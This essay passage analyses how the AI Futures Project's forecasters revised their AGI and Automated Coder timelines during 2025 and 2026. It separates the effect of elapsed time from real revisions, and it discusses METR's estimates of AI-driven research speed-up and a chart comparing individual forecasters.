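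Kokotajlo then kept the median at 2027 for two years. In December 2022 that was about four and a half years away. With a constant hazard, two years without AGI should have moved the median to 2029, so keeping it at 2027 amounted to revising the forecast up to two years earlier. Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 in February 2025, attributing the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. Rounding to whole years can also hide the effect of elapsed time until the forecast shifts all at once.

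The table gives the changes since the scenario appeared. The project uses several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.
- AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Period | Milestone and forecaster | Median before | Median after | Elapsed-time part, at most | Stated reasons for the change |
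|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 9 months later | Mostly model corrections; slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 9 months later | Model corrections |
| January to April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | 3 months later | New data; a lower bar for the milestone |
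| January to April 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | 3 months later | New data |
| April to August 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | 5 months later | New methods; assumption about slowdowns made explicit |
| April to August 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | 5 months later | New methods; assumption about slowdowns made explicit |
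| August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | end of 2028 | during 2027 | 3 months later | New data on the pace of research |

The limits in the fifth column are the full time between forecasts, which is how far the median would move if the hazard were constant. The real effect is probably smaller, since the forecasters thought the milestones less likely in the next few months than a year or two later. Only the medians in the first two rows moved in the direction elapsed time would move them, and elapsed time accounts for less than a third of each change. In the other five rows, the revision toward earlier arrival was a little larger than the published change.

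#### Corrections to the model in 2025

The lengthening of forecasts in 2025 came mostly from changes to the project's own calculations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the group's scenario and broke down the difference between the two using Lifland's parameters. The milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. With every parameter at its median value, the old model predicted January 2027 and the new one December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller speed-up of research by AI systems that can't yet do all the coding. The old model had left out the diminishing returns to software research and had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present and the milestone. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and new parameter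 estimates each added about a year.

Only 0.6 of those five years came from AI progress being slower than the old parameters implied. The other 4.4 came from changes in how the group reasoned about evidence it mostly already had.

None of the five years is due to elapsed time, because the dates being compared come from model runs with every parameter at its median. Such a run describes a single course of events and puts no probability on the months that have passed, so there is no probability to remove until the predicted date itself goes by. Elapsed time does shift the median of many simulated courses, as well as the forecasters' own medians.

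Those personal medians moved less than the model did. Lifland's April 2025 median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected the model had mistakes. His AGI median went from 2031 to January 2035.

#### An old mode and a new median

Several news outlets compared different kinds of numbers when they reported the new model. The scenario was set in 2027 because that was the modal, or most likely, year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the scenario's writers, already said that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 and that other members' medians were later. As the AI Futures Project complained, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with a date from the new model or, in one case, with Kokotajlo's new median. They also attributed the dates on the model's website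 to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's parameters.

Comparing the 2027 mode of Kokotajlo's earlier AGI forecast with the December 2030 median of his later one gives an apparent delay of about 3.5 years. The medians moved by only about 2.5 years, and up to nine months of that is elapsed time. The true revision was therefore between 1.75 and 2.5 years, perhaps half the apparent delay.

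Elapsed time also affects the mode and the median differently. Carrying a forecast forward keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining dates, so the most likely year stays the same until it has passed, while the median moves later. Comparing an old mode with a new median therefore adds the effect of elapsed time to the gap that already existed between them. The mode is useful for detecting revisions because, if the old modal year is still in the future, any change in it is a revision. But when the curve is fairly flat, a tiny change in opinion can move the mode by years.

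#### New data in 2026

In spring 2026 the medians reversed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed a revised version of METR's measurements, results from new models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time for task length. Kokotajlo cut that estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. These are all new evidence or new interpretations of evidence.

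Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold for counting an AI as an Automated Coder. It had been completing three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he reduced the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. The definition of the milestone stayed the same, and only the test result that Kokotajlo expected to correspond to it changed. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the lower threshold brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the published change. The update mentions the passage of time only in a footnote, as a reason for re-estimating how much AI currently helps programmers.

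The project had meanwhile begun to check its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they put it at 75%. They can therefore move their forecast date in either direction well before any milestone is due, depending on whether the intermediate steps have happened.

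The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added another method of this sort. Its simplest version has three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers now (twofold, in Kokotajlo's estimate), how long the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, takes to double (five months), and the speed-up at which an Automated Coder exists (twentyfold). The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If Kokotajlo measured the speed-up again three months later and still found it twofold, the projected date would also move three months later. It would move because an expected precursor, growth in the speed-up, had not appeared, rather than because the Automated Coder had not yet arrived.

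The August post described the group's timelines as slightly shorter. It also made clear for the first time that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Only some members had assumed this before. For anyone who had allowed for a slowdown, dropping it makes the date earlier even without any news about AI, so some of the five-to-eight-month change could come from a change in what they were forecasting.

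#### The November revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest revision of the year on 10 November. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November every member thought it likely to arrive during 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's median moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

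Elapsed time alone could have moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder only slightly between August and the November post. His August percentiles were January 2027 for 10%, November 2027 for 50% and April 2030 for 90%. Even if the first 10% of the probability had all fallen before the November post, ruling it out would have moved the median only to the old 55% point, one to four months later.

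The group's main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the group's most aggressive model forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

The group's model simulates many possible courses of AI development, each with a speed of research in November 2026 and an arrival date. The simulations supply the joint probabilities needed to condition on a precursor as well as on non-arrival, which few forecasters can do. Keeping only the courses with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring that the speed-up had been only 1.2-fold in May made the median later. Much of the November revision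 is therefore an elapsed-time effect in the wider sense, because it follows from what the August model already implied about such a measurement.

That result calls for caution for two reasons. First, it rests on the simulated courses that fitted, which were fewer than 4% of the total and lie at the edge of what the model covers. The group treats the surprise as a sign that the model was wrong somewhere. Second, the filtering assumes METR's figure is correct, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical pace. Simpler extrapolations in the same post mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

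Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that the estimate bears on the automation of AI research but denies that it bears on the next step. METR's work gives no new evidence to someone who expects progress from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field to stall for lack of data from other fields. This seems right, which means the estimate directly supports moving the date for the superhuman researcher earlier, but moving the date for AGI earlier also depends on an assumption the group already held about the time between the two.

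Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspecting that many of November's revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Under Nordhaus's test, that would mean forecasters had failed to use information they already had. August's probability of under 4% lends this some support. It was too low if the companies' statements were credible, but if they were not, METR's access to internal data provided new information that justified a large revision.

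### Individual revisions side by side

A chart published in April 2026 shows the forecasts of people who had predicted a date for AGI at least twice since 2023. Its creator concluded that most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

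The chart plots raw dates, so it overstates how far forecasters' views shifted later in 2025. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard and learned nothing during the year would still appear among those who moved later. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates by much more than the elapsed months, so theirs were real revisions. On Metaculus, elapsed time could explain most of the change on the strong question. Smaller moves can't be classified from the chart, because it rounds every forecast to one of four dates, which obscures how much time had passed. The same correction makes the shifts in the other two periods larger, because people moved their dates earlier when non-arrival alone would have moved them later.

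The chart's maker also had to judge which definitions of AGI were close enough to compare, and sometimes guessed how wide a person's uncertainty was. The chart is meant to exclude the effect of changes in who is forecasting, but its Metaculus line includes it.

These opinions are also not independent. Kokotajlo announced the August 2025 median after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland attributes part of a three-year drop in 2024 to spending time with people who expected AI sooner, and an earlier drop perhaps to digesting an update by Cotra. When ten such people change their forecasts in the same direction, they may be responding to the same two or three pieces of evidence, and partly to one another.

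The chart's maker says that Bayesians should not be able to predict which way they will update, and takes the record of other people's revisions as a reason to update now. This reasoning is sound for the probability of arrival by a fixed date, if "which way" means the average change over all outcomes, including arrival. It is false for median dates. A forecaster with a constant hazard knows that if nothing arrives by next spring, her median date will be later than it is today. If she moved to that later date now, she would count the same uneventful year twice.

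When Kokotajlo set out a new forecast on 30 December 2025, he mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier arrival of AGI. He planned to revisit the forecast within three months and expected to shorten his timelines. The April update shortened them by about a year and a half. If Kokotajlo also expected the probability of AGI by a given year to rise on average, the December forecast should already have included some of that revision. His prediction alone does not prove incoherence, because it concerned only the likely direction of the update.

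Lifland's medians give a slight hint of the same habit. Between 2021 and November 2025 they were 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032, 2031, 2033 and 2035, moving earlier five times and then later twice. Removing elapsed time doesn't change the direction of any of the seven moves. If each direction were a coin toss, seven moves would have at most one reversal about 11% of the time.
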